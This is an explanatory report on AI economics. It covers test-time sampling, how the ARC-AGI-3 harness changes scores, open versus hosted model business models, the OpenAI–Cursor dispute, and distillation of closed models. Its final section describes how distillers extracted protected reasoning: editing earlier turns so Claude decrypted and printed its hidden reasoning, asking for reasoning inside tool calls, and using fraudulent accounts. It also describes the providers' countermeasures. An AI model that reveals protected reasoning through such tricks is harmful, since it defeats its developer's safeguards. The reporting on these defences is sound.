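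Experiments show that a model can generate correct answers to many more problems than the system ends up answering correctly. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage on MATH, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Majority voting and reward models, which are trained to score answers, stopped improving after about 100 samples. Iyengar puts the majority vote's accuracy at about 43%. Majority voting picks the most common answer, so more samples don't help when the model's most likely answer is wrong.

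Adding a second model or more judges may not fix this. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B mostly failed on the same problems, with a correlation of 0.80 between their success rates. Judges also tend to make the same mistakes. On one set of maths problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote can make this worse, because a wrong answer that most judges accept individually will nearly always win the vote. Iyengar found that majority voting lowered the attainable precision on the maths problems but not on a set of graduate-level science questions.

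These models are small and old, and stronger ones solve far more of the same problems. But on three programming benchmarks, Iyengar found that wrong programs from more capable models were more likely to pass the tests, so better models do not remove the need for better checkers. Each fixed rule that Iyengar tried for dividing a budget between samples and checks lost at least 2.5 percentage points in some setting. Choosing the division after measuring the errors on a small labelled sample came within 0.8 points of the best possible result.

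### How much the harness changes a score

Sampling and checking use more computing on each problem. A harness can also raise a score just by giving the model a record of what it has done. The clearest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. To reward efficiency, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, scores each level by dividing a typical human's number of actions by the AI's and squaring the result, up to a cap. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for that level.

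OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the test. OpenAI examined the runs and found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out each game again on every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed both settings to match its own products, keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

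OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later found an even larger effect itself. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for OpenAI's next flagship model on unpublished games under two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features for keeping private reasoning and compacting long conversations.

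| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best results under each harness, but they come from different effort settings. With both harnesses at maximum effort, the difference is 36 points. The better result also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000. With the adapter, Astra did better with reasoning turned off than it did at maximum effort on the Standard harness. There should be little private reasoning to preserve when reasoning is off, so most of the gain at that setting probably came from how the adapter handled the game's history. ARC Prize did not test the two features separately.

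ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which harness is fairer. ARC Prize wants a common interface so that it can compare developers' models on equal terms, and it thinks a truly general AI should manage with its own notes. OpenAI recommends the settings its customers use. A company deciding what to buy needs results from those settings, but tracking progress from one model to the next requires the same harness for both. Some press coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but the like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the outlet's earlier story on this point.

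Fox and colleagues, at Duke University, tested which parts of a harness mattered. They added a complete log of every observation, action and result to an ordinary coding agent, which could search the log with code. Across several frontier models, the log raised scores on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by 18 points on average. They then gave GPT-5.5 the log with different sets of tools. It scored 23.1% when it could only read files, 27.2% with text search, 38.3% with Python as well, and 41.2% when it could also write and edit files. So storing the history was of limited use until the model could write programs to analyse it.

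The log added little in games where the current board showed nearly everything relevant. But in a game that required steering two blocks through a maze at once, the agent scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it.

Fox and colleagues also report that taking the best of five runs raised GPT-5.5's score from 41.2% to 60.1%. This repeats the coverage calculation, using the game's official score as a perfect checker. A customer without such a score could not pick out the best run as easily.

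Scores for deployed systems with fallbacks, such as Mozilla's for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, need the same care. Suppose the main model declines 10% of questions and gets 80% of the others right. Counting refusals as failures, it scores 72%. If a weaker fallback answers the declined questions and gets half of them right, the system scores 77%. A customer who calls the main model without the fallback will get the 72% performance. The provider could also change the system's score by replacing only the fallback. Outside researchers have trouble separating the main model's contribution from the fallback's.

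### Whether models absorb their wrappers

In March 2025, Alexander Doria, who trains models at the AI company Pleias, took the opposite view from Zaharia and colleagues. He argued in *The Model is the Product* (Doria, 2025) that developers were training models to do what wrappers had previously done. He distinguished agents, which direct their own use of tools, from workflows, in which ordinary code fixes the order of the steps. He wrote that most startups claiming to build agents were building workflows, and that better training would make those workflows unnecessary.

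Doria's leading example was OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI had trained a model for the task by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, instead of writing search software around an existing model. Doria's company was trying something similar with retrieval. It hoped two trained models could replace a brittle chain of steps, including routing, rewriting queries and ranking results.

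He expected this to move most of the profit to the companies that train models. He also thought that wrapper companies were helping their future competitors, because their products showed the big labs which uses were valuable and generated data on the labs' own models. In his view, the wrapper companies would have to train their own models or be overtaken. He quoted Naveen Rao, then a vice-president at Databricks, who predicted that all closed developers would stop selling API access within two to three years.

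Doria overstated how much of a tool-augmented system can be trained into the model. He described Deep Research as searching "without any external calls, prompts or orchestration", but the passage he quoted from OpenAI mentions clicking, scrolling and reading files. Software outside the model still has to fetch the pages. Through training, the model learned to choose what to search for and when to stop, decisions that a programmer would previously have written into the wrapper.

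Later evidence mostly supports him on that narrower claim. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, attribute the major recent capability gains to more reinforcement learning, and report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model. A better model also made up for a worse wrapper when Astra scored 62.7% on the minimal harness, well above the 38.3% that Sol reached with OpenAI's preferred settings. Sol scored lower even though its result came from the public games, on which it had done better than on the unpublished ones.

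The work of Fox and colleagues also suggests that elaborate wrappers are losing their advantage. Their harness has a prompt of about 30 lines. A rival harness, WorldModeler, has about 600 lines of instructions for building and updating a simulator of each game, plus helper scripts and two assistant agents. With GPT-5.5, WorldModeler scored 45.1%, only four points above the simpler harness, and used 5.8 times as many tokens. In the maze game with two blocks, the model in the simpler harness wrote a simulator without being told to. As a smaller piece of evidence, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) mentions a competition entry whose best run had all its extra machinery switched off.

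Wrapper companies have started training models too, which is what Doria recommended. Cursor used to rely mostly on other companies' models but has since trained Composer 2, a model for long programming tasks. Cursor researcher Federico Cassano discussed it in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

The prediction that closed developers would abandon their APIs looks less accurate so far, though its deadline is 2027 or 2028. In September 2026, OpenAI was still selling Astra by the token, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to TNW.

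Models are also easier to train for some kinds of work than others. Andriy Burkov, quoted in Willison (2025), points out that reinforcement learning works only when someone can assign a reward to the result. This covers mathematics, logic and code, and more recently factual questions that require several searches. When a business's work has no clear right answer, it is hard to build a checker for it and hard to reward a model for doing it well, so the business is safer from absorption.

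A thin wrapper can still matter a great deal. Astra gained 36 points from the adapter, and the log in Fox and colleagues' harness is only a text file. These components supply information that did not exist during training, such as the moves in the current game, today's electricity price, or the files that a particular employee may open, so more training cannot remove the need for them. Doria's argument applies to the instructions that tell a model how to work, and wrappers of that kind do seem to be getting thinner.

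Ideas also move from wrappers into models. In 2024 Zaharia and colleagues listed chain-of-thought, which gets a model to reason in steps before answering, as a technique for building systems. OpenAI now trains its models to reason before they reply. *AI System to Model Innovation*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this as a general route by which work outside the leading labs improves later foundation models. On this account, the two sides describe different stages of one process, in which developers first build a capability in software, and some of it later becomes part of the model while they build the next capability around it.

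Training can also tie a model to a particular harness. OpenAI trains its models with their private reasoning kept in the conversation, which helps explain why they did so badly when a harness deleted it. Doria noticed a similar problem in 2025, when Claude 3.7 worked well in Anthropic's own coding tool but poorly in Cursor. A developer that builds both the model and the harness can fit them to each other, while an outside company has to work out what setup the model works best with.

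### The same gains with open weights

None of these techniques requires secret weights. The repeated-sampling experiments used downloadable Llama models. Retrieval, sandboxes and checkers are ordinary software that can be used with any model, including an open-weight one such as Kimi K3.

Fox and colleagues ran K3 in Mini SWE Agent, a public harness of about 200 lines with a single tool for typing commands. The agent played five games in a row of NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent, and could keep its log between games. The score is a human's estimated chance of winning from the same point. K3's average best result over the five games was 11.3% with the log and 5.1% without it, so the log roughly doubled its score, much as it did for the closed GPT-5.6.

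K3's best single game reached 37.9%, above Astra's best of 20.6% on the public leaderboard. This comparison favors K3 because it played 15 series of five games with a memory of earlier attempts, while Astra played five separate games. The harness helped both K3 and GPT-5.6, but on average K3 remained well behind GPT-5.6, which reached 24.5% with the same kind of log.

An open harness can also help a closed model. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached that score with the company's open-source software, compared with 30.16% on the official harness. The company's result is self-reported and covers 25 games, the size of the public set, so the two scores are not from the same test. The published code shows how little the harness has to do. It saves the current board and a log as text files, calls the model, and waits for a file that lists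 the next moves. If the model finishes without writing the file, the harness prompts it to write one. The harness then checks the moves, plays them, and calls the model again.

Open weights make the work easier in one respect: someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine has all the text it produces and can keep, search or summarise it however they like. By contrast, ARC Prize could preserve Astra's private reasoning only through a feature of OpenAI's API, and could not read it.

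Developers can also retrain the model to suit their tools, as Cursor did when it built on an open-weight model. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2025), Will Brown argued that a company that adapts a strong open model to its task can gain abilities of its own, which a generic wrapper around someone else's API would not give it. The obstacle, he said, was that few startups could reproduce a large lab's training infrastructure.

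## Why hosted products earn more than released weights

Outsiders can build good tools around an open-weight model, so other companies may sell the finished product while the developer that published the weights still has to pay for the training.

### Recovering the cost of training

A hypothetical developer spends $500 million training a model. Serving a million tokens costs it $4, and as the only seller it can charge $10, which leaves $6 to put towards the training cost. At $6 per million tokens, it recovers the $500 million after serving about 83 trillion tokens.

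Now suppose the developer publishes the weights. Any company with suitable chips can serve the same model without having paid to train it, so it profits at any price above its serving cost. Customers have little reason to pay extra for identical weights, so competition pushes the price towards the $4 serving cost. At $4.50 the developer keeps 50 cents per million tokens and needs to serve 1,000 trillion tokens to break even, twelve times as many as before. If other hosts took three quarters of the traffic, customers would have to use 4,000 trillion tokens before the developer broke even. A host with cheaper electricity might charge $3.90, and the developer would then have to sell at a loss to keep its customers.

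Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets other companies sell access to the model without paying Z.ai. In July 2026, a hosting company called Featherless began offering it on private servers for a flat $7,500 a month (Lagonsin, 2026, *Featherless launches fixed-fee GLM 5.2 private cloud*). Featherless claims its service cuts costs by 94% compared with closed models.

Real training bills can be much larger than the one in the example. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that Reflection, a startup that develops open models, agreed to pay SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX, $150 million a month for computing power from July 2026 through 2029. That comes to about $6.3 billion if neither side ends the deal early. To cover the payments, Reflection would have to sell 25 trillion tokens a month at a margin of $6 per million tokens, or 300 trillion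 at a margin of 50 cents.

The invented example leaves out some things that help an open developer. Lower prices increase usage, and the company that trained a model often knows best how to run it cheaply. Closed developers also have rivals, which limits what they can charge. But those rivals mostly have their own training costs to recover, while the hosts that compete with an open developer have none.

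### What a hosted product adds

According to *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026), closed developers earn money mainly by charging per token for API use, selling subscriptions to consumer products, and charging companies to adapt a model to their own data.

The price of a subscription doesn't depend on how many tokens the customer uses. At the hypothetical serving cost of $4 per million tokens, a subscriber who pays $20 a month and uses a million tokens leaves the developer $16, while one who uses ten million costs the developer $20 more than they pay. The developer can make money on the average customer and limit the heaviest users. Large employers buy subscriptions in bulk. For example, the London Stock Exchange Group planned to offer ChatGPT Enterprise to about 4,000 employees, according to City AM's *Revolut and LSEG join growing list of OpenAI customers*.

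Hosting also gives the provider records of how people use the model, which can help it decide what to improve. The developer of an open model can learn from what outsiders publish, but it does not automatically see what they do on their own servers. Hosted providers can't always use such records either, because many business customers insist that the provider keep none of their data.

How easily a customer can change suppliers depends on what it has bought. A company that sends plain text to an API can often switch with modest effort, and most large companies already use several suppliers. It is harder to leave a product that stores a team's files, remembers earlier conversations and connects to the team's other software. The weights alone create none of these ties, because a customer can move the same model to another host.

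Some customers mainly need a supplier that meets their legal requirements. In September 2025, the German software company SAP announced OpenAI for Germany, a service for public-sector workers planned for 2026 (SAP, 2025). SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud would run it on Microsoft's Azure technology, and SAP planned to expand Delos to 4,000 graphics processors for AI. SAP promised that the service would meet German standards for security and control over data. An open-weight model could run on the same servers, but someone would still have to assemble the service and take responsibility for it.

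Support also matters because developers who use open models complain more about running them than about their quality. A model's only supplier can charge for all this and set different prices for consumers, small firms and governments. Once the weights are public, a customer who dislikes the price can buy the same model elsewhere.

### Companies that build on someone else's model

A company that sells a wrapper around another developer's model gets some of these advantages, but it pays the developer's price for tokens instead of the cost of serving them. If the developer sells a competing product, this can put the wrapper company at a serious disadvantage. Suppose both charge $20 a month and the other invented prices stay the same. Before staff and other expenses, they keep the following amounts per subscriber.

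| Tokens used in a month | Wrapper company keeps | Developer keeps on its own product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $10 | $16 |
| 2 million | $0 | $12 |
| 4 million | −$20 | $4 |

The developer still profits from a subscriber on whom the wrapper company loses $20. It also earns $6 on every million tokens that the wrapper company buys, so it may not want that company to fail. The wrapper company can limit use, charge by the token, send easy requests to cheaper models or train its own model.

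Cursor, a programming tool, shows how fast a wrapper company can grow. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* (2026) put its revenue at $65 million in November 2024 and $200 million in April 2025. By the time SpaceX announced a partnership with Cursor in spring 2026, its annual revenue rate was $2 billion, according to the investor Tunguz. These are sales figures, so they don't show how much Cursor had left after paying its model suppliers.

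SAP builds products on more than 70 AI models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It charges customers for completed tasks rather than for computing, so when a cheaper model can do a task well enough, SAP can keep the savings as margin. Its finance chief, Dominik Asam, said the company had removed some of the most expensive models from its products, including an internal consulting assistant. SAP expects the change to bring more than €2 billion in efficiency gains over two years, according to CNA's *SAP swaps costly AI models for cheaper alternatives*.

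The €2 billion is SAP's own forecast, and the company still expects its total AI spending to rise as more people use its products. The replacements could be smaller closed models from the same suppliers, so this is not clearly a move to open weights. The case suggests that a wrapper company with many suppliers and a fixed price per task can protect its margin, though few startups have SAP's bargaining power.

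Tunguz argued that a company needs computing power, models and distribution to win in AI programming. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each owned all three, whereas Cursor had only distribution. Cursor was by then training models too, but it lacked computing power on the scale of its suppliers. SpaceX had plenty of computing power, along with the Grok models it gained when it absorbed Musk's company xAI in February. In June it agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion. Fortune (2026) described the aim as a coding agent that could compete with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

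This is vertical integration, in which one company owns several stages of making and selling a product. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that in July SpaceX released Grok 4.5, which it had trained alongside Cursor and offered inside Cursor on every plan. SpaceX said that Grok 4.5 beat comparable models at engineering work. The company also no longer had to buy every token from a competitor.

### OpenAI's dispute with Cursor

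SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor with models on 12 November and would provide no new ones in the meantime. It could do this because its contract allowed it to cancel within a limited time after Cursor changed owners.

OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI both now belonged to SpaceX. OpenAI added that its upcoming model, Astra, made OpenAI more accountable for how customers used its technology. It called the decision "incredibly tough" and said it was giving the longest notice the contract allowed.

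Cursor co-founder Michael Truell replied that his company had been one of OpenAI's first users and had trusted it as "neutral infrastructure", according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). He said OpenAI's models accounted for about 5% of Cursor's user traffic and that he was trying to resolve the matter. Musk wrote that he "couldn't care less", according to Business Today's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* (2026).

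In *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), the market research firm IDC also saw a commercial advantage for OpenAI. It argued that losing Cursor as an outlet would push developers who wanted OpenAI's best models towards Codex, and that OpenAI was willing to give up some revenue for this. IDC also took the contractual worry seriously, since SpaceX could have used answers from OpenAI's models to train Grok, but noted that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing them.

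Developers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor by entering their own API keys and paying OpenAI directly. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explains that the keys would have worked only for chat and agent requests. They would not have covered autocomplete, automatic model selection, cloud agents or Cursor's command-line tool, so customers would have lost much of the product even though they kept access to the model.

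The cutoff never happened because OpenAI extended access when the deadline arrived. On 2 December, it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed Cursor as Grok Build. The tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI said the agreement included stronger protections for its models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms (The Standard, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, 2026).

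The new protections fit OpenAI's original explanation, but OpenAI has not described them in any detail. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays TechCrunch's unconfirmed guesses that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock market listing and that SpaceX hopes to sell OpenAI computing power. Still, the reversal counts against the idea that OpenAI was determined to reserve its best models for Codex.

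The dispute was also an unusual example of the risks facing independent wrapper companies, because Cursor was no longer independent. OpenAI had supplied Cursor for nearly four years, including while selling Codex, and gave notice only after a direct competitor bought Cursor. Anthropic had similarly restricted access to Claude for Windsurf, another programming tool, when OpenAI moved to buy it. A supplier's power to withdraw can therefore affect who can buy a wrapper company and how much they will pay.

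Anthropic, by contrast, said hours after OpenAI's announcement that it would provide more computing capacity for Claude on Cursor. IDC suggests that Anthropic wanted to protect its own access to SpaceX's data centres, for which it reportedly pays $1.25 billion a month. That motive is inferred, but each side clearly depended on the other. Cursor also had other models to offer. The same notice would have been a far greater threat to a wrapper company that sent 90% of its traffic to one supplier than to one that sent 5%.

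### Why some developers release weights anyway

A developer can profit from giving away a model if doing so increases demand for something else the developer sells. Lambert describes this as companies wanting to "commoditize their complements". Complements are products that people use together, such as printers and ink. If printers become cheaper, people buy more printers and need more ink.

Nvidia sells the chips that most AI models run on, so cheap and widely available models can increase its sales. It has backed Reflection, whose deal with SpaceXAI provides access to Nvidia's GB300 chips. But an open model may not benefit Nvidia, because anyone can adapt it to other hardware. Featherless, for example, runs GLM-5.2 on chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD. Meta can also rely on other income, from advertising, but it keeps its newest model closed.

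A new developer may release weights because few people would otherwise try its model. It gives up some sales now in the hope that users will adapt the model, recommend it and perhaps buy a later product. Jamison and Yu, economists at the University of Florida, tried to estimate whether this is worthwhile. In their economic model, developers first choose how open to make each foundation model. Application companies then choose a foundation model based on its quality, openness and cost of use. Openness can attract these companies by making a model easier to adapt, but it can also deter them if they have to maintain the model themselves.

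Using data from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, Jamison and Yu estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They argue that developers make up the difference later, because outsiders adapt the model, its developer learns from their work, and the next version attracts more users. Outsiders helped Linux, the open-source operating system, more directly by improving its code.

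The estimate of future benefits depends on the strong assumption that developers' choices about openness were in their own interests. Jamison and Yu set the costs of openness to match those choices, then attributed whatever immediate benefits could not explain to future benefits. A company that released weights to sell more chips might look much the same in this calculation. The results are therefore better evidence that openness loses money at first than they are for any particular reason developers accept the loss.

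The incentive to release a model may also weaken as the model approaches the frontier, according to Habibi (2025), which Jamison and Yu cite. A developer with one of the best models has more sales to lose by publishing it than one that is far behind and has few customers. Meta's decision to sell Muse Spark first and publish it months later fits this pattern. Kimi K3 fits less well because Moonshot AI published it when it was close to the leaders on several tests, though with conditions on commercial use.

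### Licences with revenue thresholds

Those conditions are meant to let developers publish weights without losing all the revenue to large hosts. Muse Spark Open, the open version of Meta's model, has the same $20 million threshold for hosting companies as Kimi K3. Only hosts above that threshold need a separate agreement with the developer, which can ask for a share of the revenue.

In the invented example, a royalty of $1 per million tokens would repay the $500 million after 500 trillion tokens, whichever hosts served them. The developer would have to serve twice as many tokens itself at a margin of 50 cents, but it needed only a sixth as many when it was the sole seller. The developer could not raise the royalty very far, because hosts could switch to a similar model with no license fee.

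A threshold that applies to hosting services also doesn't cover a company that runs the model only for its own staff, however much money it saves. Other licences have different thresholds. MiniMax M3's is $20 million a year, and GLM-5.3 requires a security review for companies above $10 billion. Kimi K3 also requires products with over 100 million users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Lambert says that such branding rules have mostly failed to stick, and that courts have not tested many of these licence terms.

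Developers are changing their licences in different directions. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence, then added a security condition with GLM-5.3. Google replaced its own restrictive terms for Gemma models with the permissive Apache 2.0 licence for Gemma 4.

### Revolut's move to its own servers

Revolut, a British digital bank, shows how much a large customer might save by leaving a hosted product. Its head of AI infrastructure, David Abitbol, described the change at a New York conference in October 2026. Some engineers had been spending $1,000 to $10,000 a month on AI tools with little visible return. Revolut first used Google's Gemini, then tried Claude Code with strict budgets, which led engineers to save their tokens for the hardest tasks.

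In April 2026 Revolut began running GLM-5.1, and it later moved to GLM-5.3. The system serves about 2,000 engineers on 56 Nvidia B200 chips, for an average of 30 cents per million tokens. Abitbol said the bill was a tenth of what Revolut had spent with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CzechCrunch's *Revolut vyměnil Claude za čínské modely*. He also reported that engineers spent 60% less time writing code and 70% less time getting from the start of a task to finished code.

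All these figures come from Revolut. An outside analysis found that the tenfold saving left out cloud services, staff and monitoring, and Abitbol did not say whether the company owned or rented the chips. The two versions of the saving are also hard to reconcile. TechRadar's *'We were highly skeptical about the cost of AI'* puts the price per token at about a tenth of commercial rates. If Revolut paid a tenth as much per token but its engineers used more tokens, its total bill should have fallen by less than 90%.

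The price of 30 cents also depends on how busy the chips are. Most of their cost is the same whether or not anyone uses them, so at half the traffic the average cost would rise to nearly 60 cents. Paying a closed developer by the token may be cheaper for a firm whose engineers need AI only occasionally.

The productivity gains are even harder to attribute to the model. Revolut removed its token limits at about the same time, and Key4biz's *Revolut molla Claude e preferisce modello open weight cinese* points out that the company did not separate the effects of the two changes. Engineers began using AI for debugging and routine tickets as well as for writing code. They might have done the same with unlimited access to Claude, which Revolut was unwilling to offer at Claude's prices. Cheaper tokens may therefore have produced the gain even if GLM was no better at programming.

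Revolut also had to do work that a hosted provider would normally do and that a smaller company could not easily copy. At first, engineers waited more than ten seconds for a response to begin. After several months of tuning, the team reduced this to under two seconds on the same number of chips, even as demand grew by 76%. It limited the context window to 256,000 tokens, about a quarter of what the model supports, and sent requests involving images to other models.

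Independence from a supplier may justify some of the effort of running an open model. Digitalic's *Revolut molla Claude per un’AI cinese installata in casa* (2026) notes that a US government decision suspended access to Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, and argues that nobody can switch off a model on a company's own servers. If Revolut rents its chips, its cloud provider could still cut it off. But because Revolut has the weights, it could move the same model to another provider, which Claude's users could not do in June.

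Revolut's engineers still use Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as exceptions, and City AM reported that the company was using an OpenAI model in its customer assistant, Rita. In July 2026, three months after its engineers began using GLM, Revolut (2026) started offering its retail customers up to a year of OpenAI's ChatGPT Go at no extra cost.

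## How developers hide a model's workings to prevent copying

Keeping the weights secret only partly protects a developer's investment in training, because a competitor can train its own model on the hosted system's answers, a practice called distillation. Vicuna's developers did this openly with ChatGPT conversations in 2023. Closed developers now treat unauthorised distillation as a serious threat, so they hide more of their models' output.

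### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, to copy the abilities of another, the teacher. A company that wants its student to get better at debugging might send the teacher thousands of faulty programs and save the replies. It runs each repaired program and discards the replies whose programs still fail. It then trains the student to predict the remaining replies word by word, much as developers train a base model on raw text.

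A teacher can also help less directly. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from CNAS, a Washington national security think tank, describes distillers using the teacher to invent practice tasks, clean training data and grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Grading matters most on hard tasks, because only a very capable model can judge, for example, whether a large program still works properly after someone has translated it into another programming language.

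Most distillation is uncontroversial. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) traces the idea at least to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, and notes that OpenAI sells distillation as a service. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and Ai2 used the technique for Olmo 3. The dispute is about distilling a model without its developer's permission.

### What one word position reveals

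At a given position in a text, call the teacher's probability for each possible next word (strictly, each token) p(w) and the student's q(w). If the provider returns the teacher's probabilities, the distiller can train the student to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions:

D = Σ p(w) × log(p(w) / q(w))

The sum covers every word in the vocabulary, and D is zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly. If the provider returns only text, the distiller can train on the cross-entropy of the word that the teacher actually wrote, w*:

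L = −log q(w*)

This loss is small when the student gave that word a high probability. It contains nothing about the other words the teacher considered.

For the unfinished sentence "Next year, electricity prices will", a teacher model might assign probabilities of 70% to "rise", 20% to "fall" and 10% to "stabilise", while the student model currently assigns 40%, 40% and 20%. Ordinary training adjusts each word's score in proportion to the target probability minus the student's own.

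| | rise | fall | stabilise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Student's probability | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Push if the probabilities are visible | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Push if the teacher wrote "rise" | +0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Push if the teacher wrote "fall" | −0.4 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Push if the teacher wrote "stabilise" | −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.8 |

With the probabilities, one request pushes every word in the right direction by the right amount. With text alone, there is a 20% chance that the sampled word is "fall", which pushes the student the wrong way. These errors cancel out over many samples, because the last three rows, weighted by how often each word appears, average to exactly +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1. But the distiller would need about 2,100 samples to estimate the 70% figure to within roughly one percentage point.

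Hiding the probabilities therefore makes copying more expensive but doesn't prevent it. Few distillers would sample the same position thousands of times. Instead, they collect many different texts and rely on the student model to generalise. The divergence is also hard to use when the two models divide text into different tokens, so some distillers would train on text even if they could see the probabilities.

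### What providers withhold

A provider can withhold its model's word probabilities or return only those of the few most likely words. Most recent defences, however, protect the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This reasoning shows how the model breaks a problem down, uses a tool or corrects a mistake, so another model trained on it gets worked solutions rather than just answers.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, explains how the company hides Claude's reasoning from customers. Claude's API returns the reasoning as an encrypted block, which the customer's software sends back with the next request so that Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning. Distillers found that they could get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it by editing the earlier part of the conversation before returning the block.

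When a developer sends a block of the model's reasoning back to Anthropic's API, the API now checks that it comes with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the API returns an error unless the developer has chosen to let it drop the reasoning and continue. The check covers every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only accounts created since 31 August 2026 on four slightly older models. On several models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it.

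These checks also constrain honest customers who write their own harnesses. A harness that replaces old messages with a summary changes the conversation, which the API now rejects. Anthropic offers its own tool for summarising conversations instead, and warns that dropping the reasoning can use significantly more tokens.

OpenAI shows users a summary of the model's reasoning and hides the exact text. Its API also drops protected reasoning if someone edits an earlier message (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). Software filters check the messages the model sends to outside tools, because someone distilling the model could otherwise ask it to copy its reasoning into a tool call. Google's commercial API also returned only a short summary of the reasoning in 2025.

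Providers also limit high-volume access through identity checks, usage caps and bans, and they restrict copying by contract. OpenAI's services agreement generally prohibits customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

### The allegations of February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) breaks the total down by company.

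| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic said it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and replies to political questions that would pass censorship |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use |

DeepSeek attracts much of the attention in this debate but accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges. It may have learned more than this small share implies. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces the kind of training data that encryption is supposed to protect. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic released a new Claude model, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

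The 16 million exchanges averaged fewer than 700 for each of the 24,000 accounts, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a simple cap on each account would have caught little. Anthropic instead looked for shared payment methods, coordinated timing and thousands of similar prompts across accounts. It does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

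Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, request records and, in some cases, information from other firms. It did not publish this evidence, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Moonshot has separately denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK.

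OpenAI made a similar accusation in September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes an effort, beginning in early July, to make its models reproduce their protected reasoning. The operators did not break the encryption. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence.

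### The defences of autumn 2026

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. These included the restrictions on moving and editing reasoning. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic also added a two-stage classifier, a filter trained to recognise attempts to extract reasoning, and punished repeat offenders with bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests. It often banned accounts within two hours of a campaign starting.

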